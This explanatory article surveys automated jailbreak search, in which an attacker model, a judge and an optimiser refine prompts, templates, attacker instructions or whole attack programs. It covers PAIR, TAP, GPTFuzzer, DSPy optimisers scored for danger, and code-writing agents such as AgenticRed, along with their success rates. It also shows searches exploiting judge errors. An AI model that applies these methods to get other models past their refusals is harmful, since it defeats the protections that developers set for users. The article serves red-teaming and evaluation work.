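# Automated jailbreak search with an attacker language model and a judge: how it works and how it misleads

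## What is a judge-scored jailbreak search, and why do defenders run one?

Companies that offer large language models to the public train them to refuse certain requests, such as a request for help making a weapon. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to answer anyway. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026), OpenAI's paper on an attacking model of the same name, lists rewording, fictional role-play and indirection among the usual methods. It distinguishes jailbreaks from prompt injections, in which untrusted text, such as a web page the model reads during a task, contains instructions that conflict with what the user or developer wants. Defenders can test for both with much the same tools.

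Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses before someone else does. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025), a survey from the bank Capital One, recommends it to any organisation that wants to put a language model into a product. People wrote early jailbreak prompts by hand, but *TASO* (2025) argues that this depends on human ingenuity and does not scale. In a judge-scored jailbreak search, models do most of this work. One model writes the prompts, another grades the replies, and the search uses the grades to choose which prompts to keep.

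### Four roles and one cycle

The target is the language model or application whose safeguards are being tested. The attacker is a language model that writes adversarial prompts for it. The judge scores the target's reply, and it can be a language model, a trained classifier or a simple rule. *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (2026), for example, looks for eight-grams (runs of eight consecutive units of text) that match a reference collection to check whether an attack has extracted a hidden prompt. The optimiser uses past scores to propose better text for the next round. One model often serves as both attacker and optimiser.

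Other papers use other names for these roles, and "scorer" can mean either the judge or the target. Wallace and colleagues call the target a "defender". *Reward Integrity* calls its judge a "scorer". But *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which many of these searches build on, uses "scorer LLM" for the model that carries out the task under the new prompt, the equivalent of the target.

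The search often improves a template, a reusable text with a slot for any harmful request. *Distract Large Language Models for Automatic Jailbreak Attack* (2024) splits its prompts this way, so that the template itself contains nothing sensitive. The following example shows one cycle, with placeholders for all real text and a made-up score.

| Step | Who acts | Text or score |
|---|---|---|
| Template | optimiser | [FRAMING A] {REQUEST} [CLOSING A] |
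| Filled prompt | program | [FRAMING A] [HARMFUL TASK 1] [CLOSING A] |
| Reply | target | [REPLY TEXT] |
| Score | judge | 3 out of 10 |
| Revision | optimiser | [FRAMING B] {REQUEST} [CLOSING A] |

A single score is a poor measure of a template, since some requests are easier to get past the target than others. So the program inserts many requests into the template, one at a time, and averages their scores. Suppose a template averages 3.2. The optimiser receives the template and its average, perhaps along with earlier templates and their averages, and writes a new one, which averages 4.1 on the same requests. The cycle repeats until the scores stop rising or the program reaches its limit on calls to the target.

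### The objective, and what it leaves out

Write $t$ for the template, $q_1, \dots, q_n$ for the requests, $T$ for the target and $J$ for the judge. Then $t(q_i)$ is the filled prompt, $T(t(q_i))$ is the reply, and the search looks for

$$\max_t \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J\big(q_i,\; T(t(q_i))\big).$$

If the judge scores each success as 1 and each failure as 0, the average is an attack success rate (ASR). Wallace and colleagues count the share of test cases on which at least one attack works, while other papers count the share of single attempts that work. These rates can differ widely for the same target. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, a search with 90 attempts per request would succeed on 99% of requests.

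The tester, though, does not care about $J$. The tester wants to know how often the target produces something harmful, and we can call that $H$: 1 if a reply really does the damage the request asked for, 0 if it does not. Nobody can compute $H$ cheaply, so $J$ stands in for it. For a judge that gives verdicts, the two averages are related by simple bookkeeping:

$$\text{mean } J = \text{mean } H + (\text{share of false accepts}) - (\text{share of false rejects}).$$

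A search can raise the left-hand side by finding more harmful replies or by finding more harmless replies that the judge mistakes for harmful ones. The second case is called judge hacking, whether or not anyone intended it. Suppose the judge accepts 6 out of 10 replies for template A, 5 of them correctly, and 8 out of 10 for template B, 4 of them correctly. The search keeps B because it has more acceptances, but the tester should have kept A, which has more correct ones.

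In *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023), Chao, Robey and colleagues compared six candidate judges with the majority vote of three expert annotators on 100 pairs of prompt and reply, about half of them real jailbreaks. GPT-4 agreed with the experts most often, on 88% of pairs. It wrongly counted 16% of the harmless replies as jailbreaks and missed 7% of the harmful ones. Llama Guard, an open safety classifier, wrongly counted only 7% of the harmless replies but missed 47% of the harmful ones. Chao and colleagues still chose Llama Guard because they considered it worse to count a harmless reply as a jailbreak than to miss a real one. The judges date from 2023 and the sample is small, so the exact rates are weak evidence of how judges perform today.

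The arithmetic behind them still applies. At GPT-4's two error rates from that test, if half of all replies are harmful, about 85% of the replies it accepts are harmful. This share is called judge precision. If only one reply in ten is harmful, precision drops to about 39%, because there are more harmless replies the judge can wrongly accept. A reported success is therefore less likely to be a harmful reply when the target is better defended, even if the judge has not changed.

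That calculation favors the judge because it assumes that the error rates stay constant during the search. A search selects for replies that the judge scores highly, and these may not resemble the sample used to check the judge. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) cites earlier work in which judges' accuracy against human labels fell as the attack, the model or the data changed. It also cites a finding from the StrongREJECT benchmark that many jailbreaks with high success rates were "empty", meaning that the target did not refuse but gave little real content.

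Adding another automatic check does not by itself bring $H$ into the loop. Koo, Kim and Kim (2025), in *Align to Misalign*, point out that an attack can score high on a scale from 1 to 10 and still fail, and they adjust the grading rubric until its scores agree better with success or failure. But their success label comes from a judge model with a yes-or-no prompt, so the procedure fits one $J$ to another. Koo and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and report an additional evaluation because of it.

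### Inner loop and outer loop

These systems use two loops. In the inner loop, the attacker makes repeated attempts at a single request while all reusable text stays fixed. This loop can succeed with a prompt that works only for that request. In the outer loop, the optimiser uses results from many requests to revise the reusable text so that it also works on other requests.

The phrase "outer loop" can mislead, because what changes in the loop differs from paper to paper. In *Distract*, it optimises the template. Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, leave individual prompts to the attacker and use the outer loop to improve the attacker's instructions. For Koo and colleagues, the outer loop rewrites the judge's rubric. In *SIR* (2026), which attacks agents that operate computers, it diagnoses each failed attempt, derives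 a named principle from it and adds that principle to a library that every later attempt can use. *Learning to Coordinate* (2026) describes two systems, AgenticRed and EvoSynth, that go further and optimise the testing system itself, or the attack program. Outside red teaming, Sen (2026), in *KISS Sorcar*, a paper on a coding assistant, uses the phrase for both rewriting prompts and evolving whole programs.

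What the search changes affects how its results should be interpreted. If only the template changes, a 7 in round one and a 7 in round five are on the same scale. If the rubric changes, scores from different rounds aren't directly comparable, and a rising curve could mean better attacks or a more lenient grader. If the attacker's instructions change, the search produces an attacker rather than a prompt, and the attacker's success rate depends on how many prompts it is allowed to write.

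### Where the method came from

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had one model write test questions for a chatbot built on DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher model, and a classifier pick out the offensive answers. Half a million questions, written without any feedback from the classifier, drew offensive replies 3.7% of the time, which still came to more than 18,000 failures. They then trained the question-writing model with the classifier's score as its reward, and the best version drew offensive replies over 40% of the time. By then the model was mostly repeating one successful tactic, and 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", as in asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible.

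The same paper warned that flawed classifiers may produce many false positives, and advised using such classifiers only to nominate candidates for other classifiers or people to check. People running later searches did not always follow this advice.

In 2023, Chao and colleagues introduced PAIR, which puts feedback in the attacker model's prompt instead of using it for training. PAIR shows the attacker its failed prompt, the target's reply and the score, then asks for a better attempt. TAP soon added branching to this process. Both methods work with ordinary access to the target and without retraining any model.

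The other ingredient came from work unrelated to jailbreaks. Yang and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed that a language model can serve as a general optimiser when given a list of past attempts and their scores, a method they called Optimization by PROmpting (OPRO). To optimise prompts, OPRO shows the model up to 20 of the best instructions so far, sorted from worst to best with their accuracies, along with a few sample problems, and requests a new instruction that scores higher. The program sends this prompt eight times per step, tests the new instructions on training problems and updates the list.

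On grade-school mathematics problems, one run started from the instruction "Let's solve the problem", which had a training accuracy of 60.5%, and reached 78.2% at step 6. The best instruction from that pairing of models, "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", scored 80.2% on the test set, against 71.8% for a well-known human-written one. The list of scored attempts seems to help. When Yang and colleagues asked for 50 instructions at once, without the step-by-step feedback, none beat the starting instruction.

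OPRO has limits as an optimiser. On travelling-salesman problems with 50 stops, none of the models found a shortest route, and a simple hand-designed rule did slightly better than GPT-4, the strongest model. *Understanding Large Language Models as Numerical Optimizers* (2026), which still treats OPRO as a representative method, attributes such limits to the model failing to identify the problem's structure or making mistakes in carrying out the steps. Yang and colleagues also often found overfitting, with accuracy 5% to 20% higher on the training problems than on the test problems.

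A jailbreak search can overfit to its requests in the same way, but it can also overfit to the mistakes of its judge. OPRO's mathematics experiments did not have this second problem because they could check answers against a key. Their score was therefore close to what the experimenter wanted, and the main worry was whether a good instruction would work on new problems. There is no answer key for a harmful request, so a jailbreak search depends on the judge's score.

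Judge-scored search differs from the gradient-based method in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023). That method needs models with open weights because it uses their internal gradients to choose a string of tokens that, when appended to a request, makes the model more likely to begin its reply by agreeing. The string is usually gibberish. In Chao and colleagues' comparison, the gradient-based method used about 256,000 queries per request, while PAIR used at most 90.

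### Why defenders automate the work, and who else can

The most obvious reason to automate the search is that human testers are expensive. Purpura and colleagues also note that crowdsourced attacks tend to repeat set patterns and cover little new ground. Developers also want attacks to train their models on. Wallace and colleagues argue that fixed collections of attacks are so small that a model can overfit to them and stay vulnerable to an opponent who adapts. OpenAI has used successive attacking models to train its production models since GPT-5.2. Developers can also rerun a search on each new version of a model faster than a team of people could repeat the work.

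People still find weaknesses that automated methods miss. In Perez and colleagues' comparison, 36% of the questions from paid human adversaries were themselves offensive, against at most 19% of the model-written ones, which suggests that the two groups were probing different weaknesses. Purpura and colleagues report that human panels did much better than the automated methods of the time at attacks spread over a long conversation.

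An obvious objection is that attackers can use the same tools to find jailbreaks. Chao and colleagues report that a successful search against Vicuna, an open model from 2023, cost under three cents and took about half a minute, with no special hardware. Leaking a good template is worse than leaking a single prompt, because anyone who has the template can insert any request. Some attacks also work across models. According to Help Net Security's *Automated LLM red teaming gets a learning layer*, a component that Capital One researchers had trained to choose attacks on one model worked against another without retraining.

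Researchers differ in what they release. Zou and colleagues shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publication, then released their code. The Capital One group recommends that testers report weaknesses to developers, and it shares its trained weights only with verified researchers. Withholding finished templates and trained attackers probably does more good than withholding descriptions of the loop, since the loop is short and its components can be bought. Developers keep some advantages over an outsider running the same search. OpenAI's attacker often has access to the probabilities that the target assigns to its words, and the company can train its next model on whatever the attacker finds.

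## How does the search work on a single request?

PAIR, short for Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement, is a plain example of an inner loop, and several later searches build on it.

### PAIR step by step

The attacker starts with fixed instructions that contain the request, explain the scoring scale and give a few examples. Its history of attempts is empty. Each step then runs as follows:

1. The attacker reads the history and writes two things: a short assessment of what went wrong last time, and a new prompt.
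2. The program sends only the new prompt to the target, which has no record of the earlier attempts.
3. The judge reads the prompt and the reply and gives a score from 1 to 10.
4. If the score is 10, the program stops and returns the prompt. Otherwise it adds the prompt, the reply and the score to the attacker's history.

In the earlier notation, with $A$ added for the attacker and $C_k$ for the history after step $k$:

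$$C_0 = [\,], \quad P_k \sim A(q, C_{k-1}), \quad R_k \sim T(P_k), \quad S_k = J(q, P_k, R_k), \quad C_k = C_{k-1} + [P_k, R_k, S_k].$$

The target receives each prompt on its own, so a successful prompt works as a single message, without the conversation that produced it.

The written assessment seems to help. When Chao and colleagues removed it, PAIR's success rate on 50 requests to Google's PaLM-2 fell from 72% to 56%. The small model they used as the attacker, Vicuna-13B, succeeded more often than the more capable GPT-3.5 did (72% against 58%), perhaps because it had fewer safeguards.

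PAIR runs several of these conversations in parallel, and Chao and colleagues call them streams. With $N$ streams of at most $K$ steps, the query budget is $N \times K$. The first version of the paper, from October 2023, used 20 streams of three steps, so at most 60 queries per request. (The limit of 90 given earlier comes from a later version.)

Chao and colleagues limited each stream to three steps after a test on GPT-3.5 in which the first or second query of a conversation was the most likely to succeed, with diminishing returns after that. In conversations of more than 50 steps, the attacker could get stuck repeating itself. PAIR therefore makes many fresh starts and revises each one at most twice. If no stream succeeds, a third of its 60 queries are first attempts, which the attacker writes without any feedback.

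### What TAP adds

*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) identified two kinds of waste in PAIR. All the streams begin with the same empty history, so many of their first prompts use nearly identical strategies. The attacker also drifts off topic. If the request is how to cut down a stop sign, the attacker may end up asking how to repair one, which the target will readily answer.

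Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) replaces PAIR's separate streams with a tree. In each round, the attacker writes several new versions of every surviving prompt, and a model discards those that ask for something other than the original request. The program sends the rest to the target, and the judge scores the replies. If no reply scores 10, the program keeps the prompts with the highest-scoring replies and starts another round. PAIR is the special case with one new version per prompt and no discarding.

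Mehrotra and colleagues generated four new versions of each prompt, kept ten prompts per round and ran up to ten rounds, for at most 400 queries. The toy search below generates two versions of each prompt and keeps two prompts per round, with invented scores.

| Round | Prompt | On topic? | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | yes | 3 | kept |
| 1 | B | yes | 1 | kept |
| 2 | A1 (from A) | yes | 4 | kept |
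| 2 | A2 (from A) | no | none | discarded before the target sees it |
| 2 | B1 (from B) | yes | 6 | kept |
| 2 | B2 (from B) | yes | 3 | discarded, as two prompts scored higher |
| 3 | B1a (from B1) | yes | 10 | search stops |

Branching and the topic check both improved TAP's results in tests on GPT-4 Turbo. Without branching, the success rate fell from 84% to 48%, even though Mehrotra and colleagues gave the unbranched version 40 fresh starts per request. Without the topic check, the success rate fell from 84% to 72%, and the average number of queries rose from 22.5 to 55.4. One reason for the lower success rate is that off-topic prompts can fill all ten places among the surviving prompts. The attacker was also up to 50% more likely to write an off-topic prompt when the previous one was off topic.

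### Three places where the judge's score enters

The toy search uses the judge's score for feedback, selection and stopping. The attacker sees B1, its score of 6 and the reply it got before writing B1a. The program uses the scores to keep B1 and drop B2. A score of 10 ends the search and counts as a success. TAP also uses the score for all three. PAIR uses it for feedback and stopping but not for selection, because it never compares its streams to decide which to keep.

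A wrong score has a different effect in each place the search uses it. If the judge had given B1 a 2, the program would have kept A1 and B2, and the attacker would never have written B1a. Even if the program had kept B1, the attacker would have received a low score for a near miss and might have abandoned a promising idea. A false 10 for prompt A would have been worse, because the search would have ended after one query and reported a harmless reply as a jailbreak.

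That last error can ruin an experiment. Mehrotra and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo as TAP's in-loop judge, while GPT-4 still counted the final successes. On GPT-4 Turbo, the success rate fell from 84% to 4% and the average number of queries from 22.5 to 4.4, because the weaker judge kept accepting harmless replies and ending searches early. A simple check for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" did just as badly. If the weaker judge had also counted the successes, the same runs would have looked like a highly successful attack that averaged fewer than five queries.

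Selection may matter less, at least in TAP. Mehrotra and colleagues also tried a judge that output only yes or no. Any yes ends the search, so all the candidates left after a round have the same score, and the program picks its ten survivors arbitrarily. TAP still succeeded on 86% of requests, compared with 84% using the ten-point scale, a difference of one request in 50.

Zhao, Ben-Levi and colleagues offer a likely explanation in *Diversity Helps Jailbreak Large Language Models* (2024). In the TAP runs they examined, the score jumped from 1 to 10 in a single step, which gives a search almost no gradual improvement to follow. They conclude that such methods are inherently flawed and that the attacker should aim for prompts unlike its earlier ones. That conclusion seems too strong for evidence from one judge's scale, because the attacker reads the target's replies as well as the scores, and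 another rubric might spread the scores out.

### The 2023 results and later re-runs

Chao and colleagues tested PAIR on 50 requests from AdvBench, a collection of 520 harmful requests that Zou and colleagues had released. They picked the 50 to avoid duplicates, because 24 of the 520 asked for bomb-making instructions. GPT-4 was the judge. PAIR succeeded on all 50 requests against Vicuna, 62% against GPT-4 and 60% against GPT-3.5, but only 10% against Llama 2 and 6% against each of two Claude models.

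The successful searches on GPT-4 took 16.6 queries on average. Including the failures, each of which used all 60 queries, raises the average to about 33 per request. Mehrotra and colleagues included failures when they re-ran PAIR, and reported an average of 39.6.

The table gives success rates as shares of the same 50 requests. All the targets date from before 2026, so these figures are history.

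| Source | Target | What counts as a success | PAIR | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chao and colleagues | GPT-4 | GPT-4 gives a 10 | 62% | – |
| Mehrotra and colleagues | GPT-4 | GPT-4 gives a 10 | 60% | 90% |
| Mehrotra and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 gives a 10 | 44% | 84% |
| Koo and colleagues | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini says yes to any reply | 84% | 74% |
| Koo and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o-mini says yes to any reply | 28% | 22% |

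TAP's lead over PAIR in the original comparison is probably real but smaller than it looks. Mehrotra and colleagues also labelled the replies by hand, without knowing which method had produced them. By these labels, TAP's success rate on GPT-4 Turbo fell to 76% and PAIR's rose to 58%, which cut the gap from 40 points to 18. They also reported that GPT-4, as judge, missed no jailbreaks, which is hard to reconcile with PAIR's rise. TAP could also send many more queries when a target was hard to jailbreak. On Claude 3 Opus, in 2024, TAP reached 60% against PAIR's 24%, but it averaged 116 queries per request, nearly twice PAIR's maximum.

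Query counts also depend on which calls the tester counts. Mehrotra and colleagues counted only calls to the target. Zhao and colleagues included calls to the attacker and the judge, and by that measure TAP made roughly two to three times as many calls as PAIR.

In Koo and colleagues' re-runs, PAIR's success rate fell from 84% on GPT-4o to 28% on Claude Sonnet 4. The comparison is fairly clean because the attacker, judge and requests were the same, and it suggests that Sonnet 4 was harder to break at that budget. But the lower rate doesn't show that Sonnet 4 was safe from PAIR, which reached 94% on it when run for more iterations, at a cost of around $2 per request.

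Comparing these rates with those from 2023 is much harder, because the attacker was now Llama 3.1 8B and the rule for counting successes had changed. The original PAIR uses the same score to stop the search and to count successes. Koo and colleagues instead asked a judge for a yes-or-no verdict on every logged reply, and counted a request as broken if any reply got a yes. This gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly accepts 2% of harmless replies, and its errors are independent, then 25 harmless replies have about a 40% chance of producing at least one false success. Under the original stopping rule, a stream that stops on a false 10 can also miss a real success, because it never makes the later attempts that might have worked.

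The wording of the judge's rubric also matters. Koo and colleagues rescored the replies with the same judge model but a rubric from HarmBench, another public benchmark. PAIR's rate on GPT-4o fell from 84% to 62%, and TAP's from 74% to 46%. On Sonnet 4 the order reversed, with PAIR at 22% and TAP at 24%. That gap is one request out of 50, which is too small to show which method works better on Sonnet 4.

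Other re-runs disagree by far more. With GPT-4o-mini as the target, Zhao and colleagues report that PAIR succeeded on 19% of AdvBench requests, while Koo and colleagues report 82%. Zhao and colleagues used all 520 requests, Koo and colleagues used the selected 50, and their judges differed too. It may also matter that each re-run comes from a paper proposing a rival method, whose developers had little reason to get the best out of PAIR.

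### Why every request starts from nothing

Suppose PAIR breaks one request after 40 queries and moves on to the next. The history $C_0$ is empty again, the attacker's weights haven't changed, and its instructions are the same except for the new request. The framing that worked is lost unless the attacker happens to generate it again. The parallel streams for a single request don't share what they find either. For a lesson to carry over, a person has to add it to the attacker's instructions.

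The winning prompt is also of little use for other requests. PAIR and TAP both let the attacker weave the request into a scenario written for it, so a different request can't simply be substituted. Fifty requests therefore need fifty separate searches. Mehrotra and colleagues put TAP's cost at under $3 per request with GPT-4 as the judge, which is cheap for one test but adds up when a developer wants to repeat thousands of them on each new model.

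Starting afresh for each request does help measurement, because if the judge wrongly accepts a reply, no later search builds on that error.

But a success rate from such a search shows little about the weaknesses behind it. PAIR's 62% on GPT-4 means 31 broken requests, which could reflect 31 unrelated weaknesses or one weakness that the attacker rediscovered 31 times. A developer would respond very differently to the two cases. There is slight evidence that sharing information between requests also makes a search stronger. With Claude 3.5 Haiku as the target, Koo and colleagues' system succeeded on 88% of requests when it revised its judge's rubric using results from all of them, and on 84% when it revised the rubric for each request separately.

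A template search carries over the attack text itself, so a high average score points to a weakness that many requests share.

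## How does an outer loop improve the template or the attacker's instructions?

The earliest outer loops rewrite a template. Later ones rewrite the attacker's instructions, and in 2026 several teams let a model rewrite the entire attack program.

### Mutating a pool of templates

Yu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *GPTFUZZER*, adapted fuzzing, a software-testing technique in which a tester feeds a program altered inputs and keeps the ones that trigger something new. Their inputs are jailbreak templates, and the starting pool holds 77 that people had written and shared online. Each iteration has four steps:

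1. The program picks a template from the pool.
2. ChatGPT turns it into a new one. It can write a fresh scenario in the same style, merge two templates, add text at the front, shorten or rephrase.
3. The program puts each request into the new template and sends the prompts to the target.
4. The judge marks each reply as a success or a failure. If at least one request succeeded, the new template joins the pool.

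ChatGPT never sees the scores. They only decide which templates stay in the pool and which one the program picks next.

That pick has to balance templates with good records against templates with hardly any record. One rule that Yu and colleagues tested gives each template the priority

$$\bar r + c\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{n+1}},$$

where $\bar r$ is the template's average reward so far, $n$ is the number of times the program has picked it, $N$ is the total number of iterations and $c$ is a constant. Take $c = 0.5$ after 100 iterations. A template that averages 0.4 over 30 picks has a priority of 0.67, while one that averages 0.2 over 4 picks has 0.88. The program tries the second one, despite its worse record, because 4 picks say little about it.

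Under this rule, the search can still use most of its budget on the descendants of one early success. Yu and colleagues preferred a version that arranges the templates in a family tree, sometimes mutates a parent instead of its newest descendant, and gives less reward for successes deep in the tree.

The hardest target was Llama 2 7B, so these results are dated. The best human-written template worked on 20 of 100 requests. The search then used 50,000 queries, enough to try 500 new templates on every request, and its best template worked on 60. For 87 of the requests, at least one of its five best templates worked. When the search picked templates at random, its best template worked on only 37%, and with the priority rule above, 55%.

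The gap between 60% and 55% may be noise. Yu and colleagues got a best result of 47% when they started the search from only the templates that had already worked on Llama 2, and 53% when they started from only those that had failed on every request. Failed templates probably don't make better starting points, so that six-point gap may be noise too. Each figure also seems to come from a single run.

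The 60% is also a training score, because Yu and colleagues measured it on the same 100 requests they used to run the search and pick the winner. In a separate experiment, they searched against three models at once and tested the five best templates on 100 new requests. On ChatGPT and Vicuna 7B, each new request succeeded with at least one of the five. But these two models had hardly resisted the human-written templates either, so this is weak evidence that the search generalises.

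Yu and colleagues trained the judge, a small RoBERTa classifier, on hand-labelled replies. It agreed with the labels on 96% of replies to requests it had not seen in training, compared with 92% for GPT-4. But all those replies came from ChatGPT in response to the 77 original templates. During the search, the classifier graded a different model's replies to new templates, and the 96% may not hold there. It also read only the reply, so it could not check whether the reply answered the request.

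### One template for fifty requests

*Distract Large Language Models for Automatic Jailbreak Attack* uses a judge that reads both the request and the reply. Its search resembles PAIR's, except that the attacker never sees a request. The attacker writes a template, the program tries it on 50 requests, and the attacker gets the template back with its average success rate before writing the next one. Ten parallel streams of five steps produce 50 templates, using 2,500 queries in total. The search can run in several rounds, where the best templates from one round become examples for the next, but the main experiments used only one round.

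People supplied much of the attack, and the loop finds good wordings for their idea. The attacker's instructions tell it to hide the request inside a complicated, unrelated task and to have the target set that task aside when it answers. In a test with GPT-4 as the attacker, removing the first of these instructions cut the best template's success rate on Llama 2 from 34% to 2%. Removing the second cut the rate on ChatGPT from 34% to 8%.

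*Distract* also reports success rates on requests that the search never used. The figures below are for the single best template, tested against models from 2023.

| Target | 50 search requests | 470 other AdvBench requests | 100 requests from Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 70% | 59% | 62% |
| ChatGPT | 67% | 60% | 64% |
| GPT-4 | 38% | 47% | 58% |

The drops on Llama 2 and ChatGPT look like mild overfitting, but overfitting can't explain the rise on GPT-4. That rise suggests that some sets of requests are easier than others, which also makes the drops harder to interpret. The 470 requests are also a lenient test, because AdvBench is so repetitive that some of them must be close copies of the 50. The 100 requests from another source are a better test, and the template remained effective on them.

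### What a reusable template saves

A template search runs once, and each further request then needs a single query. PAIR averages about 33 queries per request on GPT-4, counting failures. At those rates, the 2,500-query search uses fewer queries in total than PAIR after about 78 requests, while Yu and colleagues' 50,000-query search would need more than 1,500 requests to do so.

But the template succeeded on only 38% of requests to GPT-4, compared with 62% for PAIR, so queries per broken request is a fairer measure. PAIR needs about 53. For $n$ requests the template needs $(2500 + n)/(0.38n)$, which drops below 53 at about 130 requests. This threshold is rough because the two success rates come from different judges. Separate searches need fewer queries per broken request for a test set of 50 requests, but the template needs fewer for a company that checks thousands.

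The saving lasts only as long as the template works. Yu and colleagues show a template that got past one 2023 version of GPT-3.5 but failed on the next. Adding some text to the front made it work on both, and they use this example to argue for automating the rewriting. A developer can try old templates on a new model with one query per request and run another search only if the old ones fail.

However, a failed template is weaker evidence that the target resists jailbreaks than a set of failed separate searches, because the target may only have learned to recognise that template. When PAIR fails on 50 requests, 50 separate attempts to find a weakness have failed.

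### Improving the attacker's instructions

Freenor and colleagues use a loop that improves the attacker's instructions instead of a template. They worked with GPT-4o and began by measuring how good each of the attacker's prompts was.

The attacker wrote 384 different attacks, and each was sent to the target 50 times, for 19,200 calls in all. The target's replies vary at random, so the same attack can succeed on one try and fail on the next. Repeating each attack makes it possible to estimate its success rate. Most attacks had rates near zero, and a smaller group did much better. The number 384 comes from the standard formula for estimating a proportion to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence.

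Freenor and colleagues next looked for pairs of attacks that say nearly the same thing but have very different success rates. A program converts each attack to a vector that represents its meaning, finds its nearest neighbour among the other attacks, and keeps the pair if the two success rates differ by more than a set threshold. The optimiser reads the pairs and writes a passage to add to the attacker's instructions, telling the attacker to write more like the attack that worked better in each pair. Freenor and colleagues generated ten such passages and kept the one whose attacks had the highest average success rate. They kept the original instructions because a full rewrite could delete rules that the attacker needs to produce attacks at all.

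Trying each attack 50 times makes it easier to tell real differences from chance. Suppose attack A succeeds 70% of the time and its neighbour B 20%. With one try each, A succeeds and B fails in 56% of cases. In 38% of cases both get the same label, so the pair can't be used, and in 6% the labels are the wrong way round. Pairs with no real difference are a bigger problem. If two attacks both succeed 20% of the time, single tries give them opposite labels in 32% of cases, and the optimiser then looks for the cause of a difference due to chance. After 50 tries, the standard error of each rate is about 6 percentage points, so a gap of 50 points is almost certainly real.

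Freenor and colleagues tested this by running the same procedure on pairs with single-try labels, where one attack had succeeded and its neighbour had failed. This also improved on the original instructions, but by less than using repeated tries did. They show the difference as shifted curves and don't state its size. The comparison also favours repetition, because 50 tries per attack use 50 times as many calls. A tester with 19,200 calls could instead try 19,200 different attacks once each, which would give far more pairs to choose from, though with noisier labels. Freenor and colleagues did not test this, so their result supports repeated trials for a fixed set of attacks but doesn't show how best to use a fixed number of calls.

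Selection is expensive too. If each of the ten additions got the full measurement, choosing among them would take another 192,000 calls.

GPT-4o served as attacker, target and judge, and it also wrote the additions. A judge may well share blind spots with a target that is the same model, and attacks that one instance of GPT-4o tends to write may work unusually well on another. The attacker made up its own attacks, so there was no fixed list of requests to split into training and test sets. The natural test would have been to try a second target application or a second judge, but Freenor and colleagues report neither. They say the method's success on other targets needs further study.

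### Ordinary prompt optimisers and a danger score

Anyone can now download a prompt optimiser. DSPy, a programming framework that developers use to tune the prompts in their own applications, comes with several. In *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking*, Shamsi, Chekuru and colleagues (2026) took three of them and replaced the usual accuracy measure with a danger score from 0 to 1, which GPT-5.1 assigned to each reply.

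They optimised the target's own system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of every conversation. Like a template, it surrounds every request, but an ordinary chatbot user can't change it. The results therefore apply to someone who runs an open model or builds an application on a commercial one.

The search used 150 requests from two public test sets. The table gives the average danger score with a one-line starting prompt and after each optimiser finished.

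| Target | Start | MIPROv2 | GEPA | SIMBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.09 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.77 |

SIMBA got the highest score on every model, in at most four optimisation steps. Shamsi and colleagues rank GEPA above MIPROv2, but GEPA scored higher on only two of the four models. Gemini's replies had already scored 0.65 before any optimisation, so its small rise doesn't show that it resisted.

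An average of 0.79 could come from a mixture of refusals and fully harmful replies, or from replies that were all fairly harmful, so it is not a success rate of 79%. GPT-5.1 was the in-loop judge, since it supplied the score that the optimisers were raising. Shamsi and colleagues call it an independent evaluator, and it does come from a different company than the four targets. The only other check was a hand review of 25 replies, in which the scores matched the researchers' view. The researchers don't say whether the final averages come from requests outside the 150. The rise on Qwen is so large that overfitting is unlikely to explain most of it, but the rise from 0.05 to 0.10 on Claude under MIPROv2 could easily be an artefact.

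### Rewriting the whole attack program

A person still designs the procedure that uses the template or instructions, and fixes its order of steps and its rule for what to keep. Three projects from 2026 let a model change the procedure itself.

In *AGENTICRED*, Yuan, Nöther and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write complete attack systems as code. The code can call the target and the judge, so a system can try several prompts on a request and stop when the judge accepts a reply. GPT-5 starts with an archive of two existing systems and their success rates, and writes three new systems in each generation. The program tests each new system on 16 requests, tests the best of the three on 50, and adds that one to the archive. After at most six generations against Llama 2 7B, the best system reached a success rate of 96%, 46 percentage points above the better starting system.

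Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri (2026), in *AUTORISE*, gave a coding agent, Claude Code, a single file of attack code to edit. After each edit the code runs for five minutes, and three judge models from different companies vote on every reply. The agent keeps the edit if this score goes up and reverts it otherwise:

$$S = 0.6 \times \text{success rate} + 0.1 \times (\text{diversity} + \text{novelty} + \text{category coverage} + \text{target coverage}).$$

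The last four terms are there to stop the agent from repeating one trick, as Perez and colleagues' trained question-writer did in 2022.

To test whether the freedom to write code matters, Gautam and colleagues ran the loop against GPT-4.1 under three sets of rules, for 30 cycles each. The success rate in the later cycles averaged 46% when the agent could change only numbers, such as how often to use each technique, 64% when it could also add new techniques as text, and 79% when it had full control of the code. The best single cycles under the last two sets of rules were much closer, at 83% and 85%. Control of the code therefore seems to have helped the agent sustain a high success rate more than reach one, though this is tentative because there was apparently only one run for each set of rules.

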